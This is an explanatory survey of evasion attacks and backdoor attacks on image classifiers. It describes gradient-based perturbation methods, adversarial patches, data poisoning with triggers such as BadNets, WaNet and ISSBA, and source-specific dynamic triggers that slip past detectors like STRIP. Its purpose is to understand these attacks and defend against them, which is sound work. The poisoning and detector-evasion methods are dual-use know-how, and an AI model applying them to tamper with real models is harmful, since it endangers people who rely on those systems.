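# Evasion attacks and backdoor attacks on image classifiers, and the case for one defence against both

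## What are evasion and backdoor attacks?

Evasion attacks and backdoor attacks are two ways of making an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, give wrong answers. An evasion attack alters a picture so that an untouched classifier misclassifies it. A backdoor attack tampers with the classifier itself, usually through its training data, so that the attacker can later trigger a chosen error with a chosen pattern. Researchers have mostly built defences against one attack or the other. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Game for Adversarial Disillusion with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Generative AI*, argue that a single framework should cover both. Whether they are right depends on how much the two attacks have in common.

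### The classifier

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds a number, usually from 0 to 255, for each of three colours. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A classifier takes these numbers as input and returns one score for each class. The traffic-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) has three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. For a photograph of a stop sign, such a classifier might return the scores 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. Its answer would be "stop sign", the class with the highest score.

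The classifier is a function F(x; Θ), where x is the list of pixel values and Θ is the set of adjustable parameters, often millions of numbers. In a neural network, these parameters are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. A last step rescales the output into scores that sum to 1. The parameters determine how the network classifies a stop sign, since the program contains no explicit rules about octagons or red paint.

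Training is the search for good weights. The trainer needs a set of images with correct labels and a loss function L, which gives a large number when the scores disagree with the label and a small one when they agree. Training looks for the parameters that make the total loss over all n training images as small as possible:

minimise over Θ: L(F(x₁; Θ), y₁) + L(F(x₂; Θ), y₂) + … + L(F(xₙ; Θ), yₙ)

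Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The trainer then tests the network on labelled photographs that were not used in training. For security, it matters that this procedure assumes the labels are correct and guarantees nothing about images that differ even slightly from those in the training set.

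Every possible image can be pictured as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. Good test results mean that ordinary photographs of stop signs fall on the right side of the boundary, but they do not measure how far the photographs are from it.

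### One stop sign, two attacks

Take a photograph of a stop sign that the classifier reads correctly. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the classifier alone and adds a small change δ to the pixel values, so that the new image x + δ falls on the wrong side of the boundary. A perturbation budget, written ε, limits the change. A common budget is 8/255, which means that no pixel value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. People looking at the result still see a stop sign. The attacker's problem looks much like the trainer's, turned round:

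maximise over δ: L(F(x + δ; Θ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in size

The trainer lowers the loss by changing the classifier's parameters Θ, whereas an evasion attacker keeps Θ fixed and raises the loss by changing the image, usually using the loss's gradient. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong class, while in a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular one.

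A backdoor attack starts much earlier, when the network is trained. Gu and colleagues took training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each, and labelled the results as speed-limit signs. They trained a network on these together with the ordinary photographs. Because training lowers the loss over the whole set, the network learned both to recognise traffic signs and to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. The square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class. The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered photographs, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have seen little sign of a problem. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it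 note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

When Gu and colleagues repeated the attack with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the backdoored network classified only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the clean network. A class-by-class test might have caught it. Still, backdoor attacks aim to stay hidden, unlike older kinds of data poisoning. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) explains that those older attacks try to reduce accuracy on all inputs, which makes them noticeable in testing.

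Whether an attack uses pixel noise or a sticker does not determine whether it is an evasion or a backdoor attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an evasion attack in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs. Nobody had altered the classifier, so the researchers had to find a sticker pattern that would fool it. In their backdoor attack, Gu and colleagues could use a yellow square, a bomb or a flower because they had trained the network to respond to the sticker.

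### Where the attacks differ

| | Evasion attack | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | At the time of use | Usually before or during training, then again at the time of use to show the trigger |
| What access the attacker needs | The input image, plus knowledge of the model, answers from it, or a similar model to practise on | The training data, training process, code or weights, plus the input image |
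| What the attacker alters | The image only | The model, and later the image |
| Computed for each image or shared | Usually computed for each image | Usually one trigger for many images |
| Who chooses the error | The attacker, if the attack is targeted; otherwise any wrong class will do | The attacker, usually when planting the backdoor |
| What the defender can inspect | The incoming image and the model's response to it | The same, and also the training data and the model, if the defender has them |

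According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the images at the time of use. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in other ways, such as by controlling the source code, but the backdoor still does nothing until someone presents the trigger.

The last row depends on the stage at which the defender acts. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by stage. Before training, the defender controls the data and the design of the model. During training, the defender controls the whole procedure. A defender who receives a finished model has only that model and perhaps a small set of clean images, and at the time of use the defender controls only the inputs. An evasion attack leaves no evidence until the altered image arrives, so the time of use is the only stage at which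 the defender can find evidence of both attacks.

Universal perturbations, a kind of evasion attack, blur the distinction in the table's fourth row. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier on many different images, much as a trigger does. Gao and colleagues compare it to a "ghost" backdoor that is present in a clean model without anyone having put it there. They note, however, that the attacker has to compute a universal perturbation from the model but can choose anything as a trigger, and that triggers usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

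### A backdoored model has both problems

A backdoored classifier is also open to evasion attacks. It has a decision boundary like any other classifier, so an attacker can ignore the trigger and compute a perturbation. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, did this while testing a detector. They planted five backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then ran evasion attacks on those networks. Six methods that use full knowledge of the network succeeded on between 77% and 96% of the images. A seventh, which uses only the network's answers, succeeded on 144 of 200. These results show that a backdoor does not protect a network from evasion, but they do not show whether it makes evasion easier.

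The trigger has no special meaning to a clean model, though it can still lower the model's accuracy. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on signs of all three classes, a clean network's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A network that they had trained to give a random wrong answer whenever the square appeared fell to 1.3%. The clean network lost the most accuracy on speed-limit signs, dropping from 88.3% to 72.6%, perhaps because the square hides part of the sign. Mud or a branch might do the same kind of damage, and this damage gives the attacker no control over the answer. The exception would be a trigger that also happens to be a universal perturbation.

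Removing a backdoor, even perfectly, leaves a model that is still open to evasion. Wu and colleagues warn that adversarial training, a defence against evasion in which the trainer generates adversarial examples during training and labels them correctly, may fail against a backdoor introduced through the data. In 2017, Gu and colleagues argued that adversarial examples look like bugs that someone might fix. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if that happened, because neural networks are meant to pick out features of an image and treat them specially.

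### Access and measurement

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case. The definition includes adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a defence the attacker knows about. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights.

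These labels suit evasion attacks better than backdoor attacks, where the attacker's control over training matters more than what they know. Gao and colleagues note that an attacker who slips malicious code into a widely used machine-learning library doesn't need to see the victim's data or the design of the victim's model. They rate this as the method that requires the least from the attacker and could affect the most victims.

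The experiments repeatedly use four measures, including clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a specified evasion attack. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 sign photographs correctly, but only 300 after an evasion attack with a budget of 8/255, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 30%. Readers need to know the attack and its budget to interpret robust accuracy, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable classifier look robust.

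Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended error. A targeted attack can also cause other errors, so its success rate and the classifier's accuracy need not add up to 100%. If a classifier reads 60% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, 15% as warning signs and 25% correctly, the attack success rate is 60% and the accuracy is 25%. If an image already belongs to the target class, such as a speed-limit sign with the sticker on it, reading it as a speed-limit sign would count as both a successful attack and a correct classification. Chang and colleagues leave such images out when they compute accuracy under targeted attacks.

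Some defences try to flag malicious images rather than correct the classifier's answer. The false rejection rate of such a detector is the share of ordinary images it wrongly flags. Fu and colleagues let the defender fix this rate in advance, typically at 1% to 5%. If one image in 10,000 is malicious, even a 1% rate produces about a hundred false alarms for every real attack. The share of attacks a detector catches means little unless the false rejection rate is reported too, because a detector that rejected every image would catch every attack.

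### Deductive and inductive illusions

Chang and colleagues call the product of an evasion attack, such as the stop sign with altered pixels, a deductive illusion, because the attacker derives a specific stimulus from the model's general decision logic. They call the product of a backdoor attack, such as the stop sign with the Post-it note, an inductive illusion, because specific stimuli placed in the training data shape that general logic.

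Chang and colleagues write an image altered by an evasion attack as x + δ, one altered by a backdoor attack as x + ι, and one that carries both changes as x + δ + ι. This notation makes the two attacks look like one problem, the removal of something an attacker added to an image, and they propose a defence in which a generative AI system redraws the image. However, a sticker covers pixels instead of adding to them, so the same sticker gives a different ι on every photograph. More importantly, the notation leaves out the classifier, and x + ι fools the classifier only if somebody has trained it to respond to ι.

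The word "illusion" has another meaning in the same field. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, study encoders that turn pictures, sounds and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture of a dog ends up close to a recording of a bark. Their attack perturbs a picture or sound so that its embedding is close to that of an unrelated input the attacker chooses, such as a line of text. The error then carries over to every program that relies on the encoder. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, use the term in the same sense. Zhang and colleagues attack unmodified models at the time of use and explicitly distinguish their attack from backdoors. Their adversarial illusions are therefore all evasion attacks, and an "inductive illusion" in Chang and colleagues' sense would not count as an adversarial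 illusion.

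## How does an evasion attack cross a decision boundary?

An evasion attacker searches within the budget for the change δ that raises the loss the most. The attacker uses the loss rather than the label because the loss rises gradually as the score for the correct class y falls, while the label stays the same until the image crosses the boundary. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss computed with the target class in place of y. In both cases, x + δ must still be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 255.

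### Measuring the change

Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so that one step becomes 1/255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three measures of size in common use:

- l-infinity, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value.
- l-2, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), is ordinary straight-line distance.
- l-0, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of pixels that differ, however large the difference.

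Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and compare two changes to it:

| | Every value moves by 8/255 | One black pixel turns white |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.031 | 1 |
| l-2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| l-0 | 1,024 pixels | 1 pixel |

The two changes have almost equal l-2 sizes, although one looks like faint grain and the other like a white dot. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the grain but not the dot, while an l-0 budget of one pixel does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures perfectly matches what people see as similar. A robust accuracy figure therefore applies only to one measure and one budget.

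### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph scores 0.5.

The attacker may move each value by 8/255, or about 0.0314. Moving one value against the sign of its weight lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314. Doing this to all 3,072 values lowers it by 0.96, to −0.46. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. Both changes have the same size under all three measures, but the first moves the score about 55 times as far. A classifier can therefore tolerate random camera noise and still misclassify a photograph that an attacker has changed by no more than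 that noise would.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and weights of average size m, an aligned change moves the score by ε × m × n. The l-infinity budget ε stays the same as pictures get larger, but n grows. When the weights are all the same size, an aligned change moves the score √n times as far as a typical change with random signs, which is 388 times as far for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. They tested the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was large, a quarter of the full pixel range, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

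### Following the gradient

For small changes to an image, the gradient of a neural network's loss, written ∇ₓL, can stand in for the weights of the linear example. It is needed because the network has no single list of weights that ties each pixel to the score. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. An attacker who knows the network can compute it efficiently with backpropagation, which is also used in training.

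The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(F(x; Θ), y))

With a budget of 8/255, each pixel value goes up by 8 steps where the gradient is positive and down by 8 where it is negative. In 2014, a single step of this kind, with a larger budget of a quarter of the pixel range, made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

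The weakness of the method is that the gradient describes the loss only near x. Eight steps away, the direction that raises the loss fastest may be different. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(F(xₜ; Θ), y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest value inside it. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If upward steps of 2 take it to 108, the projection cancels a further step to 110. The attacker usually begins from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the search from several such points.

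Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training. It classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the one-step method would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points compared with the twenty-step result.

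To find out whether PGD gets stuck at poor solutions, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were all similar. The researchers conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better, but acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. Robust accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack could lower that limit.

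These methods remain the standard tests. In 2025, Chang and colleagues ran both at a budget of 8/255 against a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that splits a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. They added a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and another that randomly resizes or pads the image at each step, to make the result harder for a defence to undo. All four attacks could be used without a new theory because a transformer also has a gradient.

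### Finding the smallest change

Other attacks have no fixed budget and look for the shortest route across the boundary. For a linear classifier, the distance from an image to the boundary is exactly its score divided by the l-2 norm of the weights, and the shortest route is parallel to the weight vector. The photograph that scored 0.5 is 0.90 from the boundary, and changing each value by just over 4/255 is enough to reach it.

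*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this to neural networks. Its algorithm treats the network as linear around the current image, finds the nearest boundary with any other class and moves the image there. Because the real boundary is curved, the image usually falls short, so the algorithm repeats the calculation from the new position. Once the label changes, it increases the total change by 2% to make sure the image is past the boundary. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, the average change was 0.19% of the image's l-2 size, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. Comparing l-2 sizes favours DeepFool, because the fast gradient sign method works within an l-infinity limit and changes every pixel equally, whether or not the pixel matters much. DeepFool also took ten times as long and is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

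Carlini and Wagner went further with a targeted attack that balances two aims in one formula:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

The function g compares the target class's raw score with the highest raw score of any other class, and it falls to zero or below once the target class wins. The constant c sets the weight given to g relative to keeping δ small. If c is too low, the image stays in its original class, and if it is too high, the search crosses the boundary with a larger change than necessary. The attack therefore tries a series of values to find the smallest c that works, running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. It then rounds the result, because real pixel values are whole numbers. If rounding makes the attack fail, it adjusts one value at a time until the attack works again. In one case, Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit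 of each pixel, which moves a value by a single step out of 255.

### Attacking without the gradient

All of these attacks need the network's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can send images to the classifier and learn from its outputs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. Scores let the attacker tell whether a trial change has brought the image closer to the boundary. An attacker with only labels learns which side of the boundary each trial image is on, and has to work out the boundary's position from many outputs.

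Some score-based attacks use trial and selection instead of the gradient. Chang and colleagues used an evolutionary attack, which mutates and recombines candidate changes and keeps the most successful. They limited it to five patches of 15 by 15 pixels, about 2% of the image, but did not limit how much those pixels could change.

The attacker can also avoid experimenting on the victim's classifier, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another. The attacker can train a substitute, attack it with PGD and send the resulting images to the real target. The attack is usually weaker after transfer. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network kept 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD aimed at the network itself, but 64.2% when the attack was aimed at a separately trained copy. When the substitute had the same design but ordinary training,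 accuracy was 86.0% and the attack had hardly any effect, so a poor choice of substitute can make a black-box attack look harmless.

### One pattern for many images

The attacks so far compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would change the label of nearly all images. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern v and goes through a set of 10,000 images. For each image whose label v doesn't yet change, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition to v that would push the image over the boundary, adds it to v and projects v back into the budget. After several passes, v changes the label of most images in the set.

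The patterns changed no pixel value by more than 10 steps out of 255, but they changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on the network. A pattern computed from VGG-19 also transferred to five other networks, changing at least 53% of the labels each one gave. The attack did not target particular wrong labels, yet on GoogLeNet the wrong labels clustered in a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of image space, so pushing an image in almost any suitable direction moves it into one of them.

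An adversarial patch alters a small area of an image, with no limit on how much each pixel in that area can change. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes patches that people can print, place anywhere in a scene and photograph from different angles. When a sticker designed to produce the label "toaster" lay on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. Such patches work across scenes and angles because the attacker optimises one patch over many images and transformations at once. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) also optimises each patch over several networks, so that it works on classifiers the attacker has never seen.

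The toaster sticker closely resembles a backdoor trigger, since anyone who puts it in view gets the chosen error. But Brown and colleagues had to search for a pattern that an honestly trained network already associated with toasters, whereas Gu and colleagues could choose their yellow square freely. The cure also differs, because a backdoor is a particular association that somebody planted, while a network open to universal perturbations has more patterns for an attacker to find. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave one network extra training on images carrying ten of their universal patterns, they could still compute a new pattern that changed 76.2% of its labels, compared with 93.7% before the training.

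A defender who sees only the incoming photograph cannot tell whether a sticker is a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch. Testing the sticker on a second, trusted classifier would only partly help. If that classifier also labels the image "toaster", the sticker is probably a patch, but if it labels the image correctly, the sticker could be either a trigger or a patch that failed to transfer.

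### Why do adversarial examples exist?

When adversarial examples were discovered in 2013, some researchers suspected that they arose because deep networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too close to linear. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make training easier, but these components also let many small changes add up, as in the 3,072-value example. The one-step attack's success supports this view, as does the fact that truly linear classifiers can be fooled too. Carlini and Wagner found further evidence when they gradually changed 1,000 test images into their adversarial versions and saw the target class's raw score rise almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.

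*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against the strict version of the linear explanation. It examines networks that consist of many exactly linear pieces joined together. The path between an image and its adversarial version crossed many pieces, whereas both should lie in the same piece if the explanation were literally true. The direction of the fast gradient sign method also tended to cross more pieces than a random direction did. Because the slope can change only slightly from one piece to the next, these results are compatible with a weaker claim, that the score often changes steadily enough for a gradient to be a good guide.

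Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why a network depends on such faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that it does so because the patterns are useful. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and calls it useful if that number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated even after an attacker makes the worst change within the budget, and non-robust if the attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation. Suppose a faint texture measures about +0.01 in cat pictures and −0.01 in dog pictures, with little variation within each class. The texture predicts the label very well, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.03 can reverse the correlation.

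To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled a cat, so almost the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible objects would lower its score. It still scored 43.7%. The tiny perturbations must therefore have carried information about the classes.

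This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled set and found that the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

They cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran built without using fragile features, so these features cannot be the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are generally useful. This doubt is reasonable because, in the relabelling experiment, a classifier trained on labelled images determined which patterns went into the new set.

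If Ilyas and colleagues are broadly right, evasion and backdoor attacks both work because training uses any pattern that predicts the label. But a conspicuous trigger such as the yellow square would count as a robust feature under their definition, because it predicts the target class in the tampered data and a change of 8/255 per pixel value is too small to add it to a sign or hide it. A defender who stopped a network from relying on fragile patterns could therefore leave such a backdoor in place.

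## How is a backdoor planted and triggered?

A backdoor attacker can leave the training program alone and change only the examples it has to fit. Let T be the operation that adds the trigger to an image, such as pasting on a yellow square, and let t be the target class. If the attacker has poisoned m of the n training images, the total loss that training minimises has two parts:

minimise over Θ: [sum of L(F(x; Θ), y) over the n − m clean images] + [sum of L(F(T(x); Θ), t) over the m poisoned images]

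The ratio m/n is the poisoning rate. One network can make both sums small because a stop sign and the same stop sign with a yellow square are different points in image space. Tests on ordinary photographs measure only the first sum.

*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), gives a more general formula that weights the second sum and adds a third term for how easily a person or a program could notice the poisoned images. The attack of Gu and colleagues, known as BadNets after their paper, does not account for this third term, but many later attacks are designed to reduce it.

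### Why a few hundred images can be enough

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 1% means 500 images. These can have a large effect on training because the loss is much higher for images whose labelled class gets a low score. L is often minus the natural logarithm of that score. Suppose a network has learned the clean images but not the trigger. It gives the correct class a score of 0.99 on each of the 49,500 clean images, and it gives t a score of 0.001 on each of the 500 poisoned ones. Each clean image then adds about 0.01 to the total loss, and each poisoned image adds about 6.9. The poisoned images account for 87% of the loss, so the next training steps will mostly reduce that part.

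Five hundred images with random wrong labels would add about as much loss, but the network would have to memorise them one by one. Poisoned images share a trigger, so the network can fit them all by learning a single new association. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so this association barely increases the first sum. Nguyen and Tran (2021) tested fainter triggers in *WaNet*, an attack that uses a slight distortion of the picture as its trigger. As they weakened the distortion, accuracy on clean images held steady but attack success fell. They suggest that the network was treating the poisoned images as ordinary labelling mistakes.

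Someone who looked through 100 randomly chosen training images at a 1% poisoning rate would have a 37% chance of seeing no poisoned ones. Checking one class at a time works better. If the 500 poisoned images are added to a target class with 5,000 genuine images, about one in eleven images with that label is poisoned.

The lowest poisoning rate that works is uncertain. Fu and colleagues used 1% for four of their five backdoors and 5%, or 2,500 images, for WaNet, which did not succeed often enough at 1%. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists 7% for BadNets and 10% for WaNet as the lowest rates that gave more than 90% success, although both teams worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and the same network design. The paper also gives a range of 0.5% to 7% for a group of attacks that includes both attacks. The minimum rate evidently depends on the exact trigger and training recipe.

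### Inside BadNets

Gu and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten digits before traffic signs. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. They trained 90 networks, one for each way of misreading one digit as another. On ordinary digits, the clean network had an error rate of 0.5%, and the 90 backdoored networks had error rates at most 0.17 percentage points higher. On digits with the extra pixel, every backdoored network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time.

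In another version, the wrong label depended on the digit, so the network labelled a 3 with the trigger as a 4 and a 4 with the trigger as a 5. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The network still had to recognise the digit to give the intended wrong label, so the trigger had not simply replaced normal classification.

An engineer could build a backdoored digit classifier from one network that classifies digits, another that detects the trigger and a final step that combines their outputs, but an attacker cannot add these parts when the customer has specified the design. Training on poisoned data instead fits a trigger detector into the existing weights. Gu and colleagues found filters (small pattern detectors) in the first layer of the digit networks that responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in their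 last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. Gu and colleagues think the networks differ partly because signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to assemble its sticker detector over several layers.

### Less conspicuous triggers

Blending mixes a faint copy of a second picture into the whole image:

T(x) = (1 − λ)x + λp

Here p is the added picture and λ is its strength. Fu and colleagues used a picture of Hello Kitty with λ = 0.1. A pixel value of 100 under a Hello Kitty pixel of 200 becomes 110, and no value can change by more than 25.5.

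WaNet shifts an image's existing pixels slightly, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched a little in several places, and adds no new content. Nguyen and Tran apply the same warp to every poisoned image, but the resulting pixel changes differ from picture to picture. With 10% of the training images poisoned, a CIFAR-10 network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and gave the target class for 99.55% of warped ones. The backdoor also worked on 96% of the photographs that the researchers took of images on a screen.

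To test how visible the warping was, Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and asked them to sort 50 traffic-sign images, half of them warped, into genuine and altered. The participants were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. They mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they caught most of the images that the paper calls undetectable by humans.

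Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, gave every image its own trigger. Their attack, usually called ISSBA, uses a neural network to hide the same short string of text in each picture as faint noise that varies with the picture. On a 200-class part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of images at a poisoning rate of 10%. Clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% without poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack still succeeded on more than 95% of images.

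A trigger described as "invisible" can still be large by the measures used for evasion attacks. The largest change to any pixel value was about 83 steps out of 255 for ISSBA and 23 for a blended white square. Li, Li and colleagues nonetheless judged their own ISSBA images natural and the blended square quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds. Both triggers exceed the common evasion budget of 8/255, so robust accuracy at that budget does not measure protection against either.

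Even if the trigger is invisible, a reviewer can still spot any of these poisoned images by its wrong label, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. But this makes the trigger harder to plant, because a network can recognise a speed-limit sign from its digits without learning the trigger. Such an image may already score 0.99 for its label, so it adds only 0.01 to the total loss.

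According to Li, Jiang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues got round this by altering the target-class images before adding the trigger. They used either a generative model or adversarial perturbations, a technique from evasion attacks, to make the images' normal features less useful for classification.

### Universal and partial backdoors

Fu and colleagues distinguish a universal backdoor, whose trigger makes the classifier assign images of any class to the target class, from a partial one, which works only on images of a chosen source class. Either kind could use the same trigger, such as a yellow square. In a partial backdoor, the square might make the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on warning signs.

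To make a backdoor partial, the attacker can add a third group of training images, taken from the other classes, that have the trigger but keep their true labels. The square alone then no longer predicts the target class, so the network has to learn the combination "stop sign and square". Gu and colleagues reported the success of their main traffic-sign attack only for stop signs, so their figures don't show whether the network would also have classified a warning sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

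A partial backdoor gives the attacker fewer opportunities, but it is harder to find by testing. A defender who guessed the right sticker and tried it on a hundred warning signs would see nothing unusual.

### Why source-specific dynamic triggers evade detectors

Source-specific dynamic triggers (SSDT) combine a partial backdoor with a trigger that changes from image to image. This combination removes a regularity that many detectors depend on. Some detectors search for one pattern that would send any image to the same class, but with SSDT there may be no such pattern. Others, such as STRIP, overlay a suspicious image with various clean ones and raise an alarm if the predicted class stays the same. A fixed universal trigger tends to survive the overlay and keep producing the target class. A trigger made for one image may stop working under the overlay, so the predictions vary as they would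 for a clean image. The overlay may also disable a partial backdoor by making the image look less like the source class.

*The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022) measured the effect of changing triggers alone. STRIP's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was about 92% against universal backdoors but below 30% against dynamic ones. Detectors that examine the network's internal response have trouble with SSDT because, according to *BAN* (2024), the internal features of SSDT images lie close to those of clean images.

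Even when every image gets a different trigger, a trigger made for one image can work on another. Li, Li and colleagues tested this by adding the noise computed for one image to a different one. The attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on a dataset of faces, perhaps because faces have so much in common. With the face network, a defender who isolated one trigger could probably have reproduced the attack on photographs of other people.

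Fu and colleagues report that SSDT evades every earlier detector that screens images one at a time, except one called TED. The same paper introduced both TED and SSDT, so TED's success against SSDT was not an independent test. TED's developers have since strengthened it against attackers who adapt to it, in *TED-LaST* (2025).

### Routes into a model

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. People who train classifiers often collect images from the internet or download datasets assembled by strangers, and an attacker can contribute poisoned images to either. Such an attacker cannot change the training program and may know nothing about the network. ISSBA needs no more access than this. The victim still controls the data, the training and the finished model, and can look for the attack in all of them.

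Outsourced training gives the attacker much more freedom. The customer sends a network design and training data to a cloud service, receives a set of weights and checks their accuracy on images the service has not seen. A dishonest service can poison the data and also adjust the training settings. Gu and colleagues had to adjust the settings in some of their digit attacks to get the network to learn both the normal task and the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran also assume an attacker who controls training.

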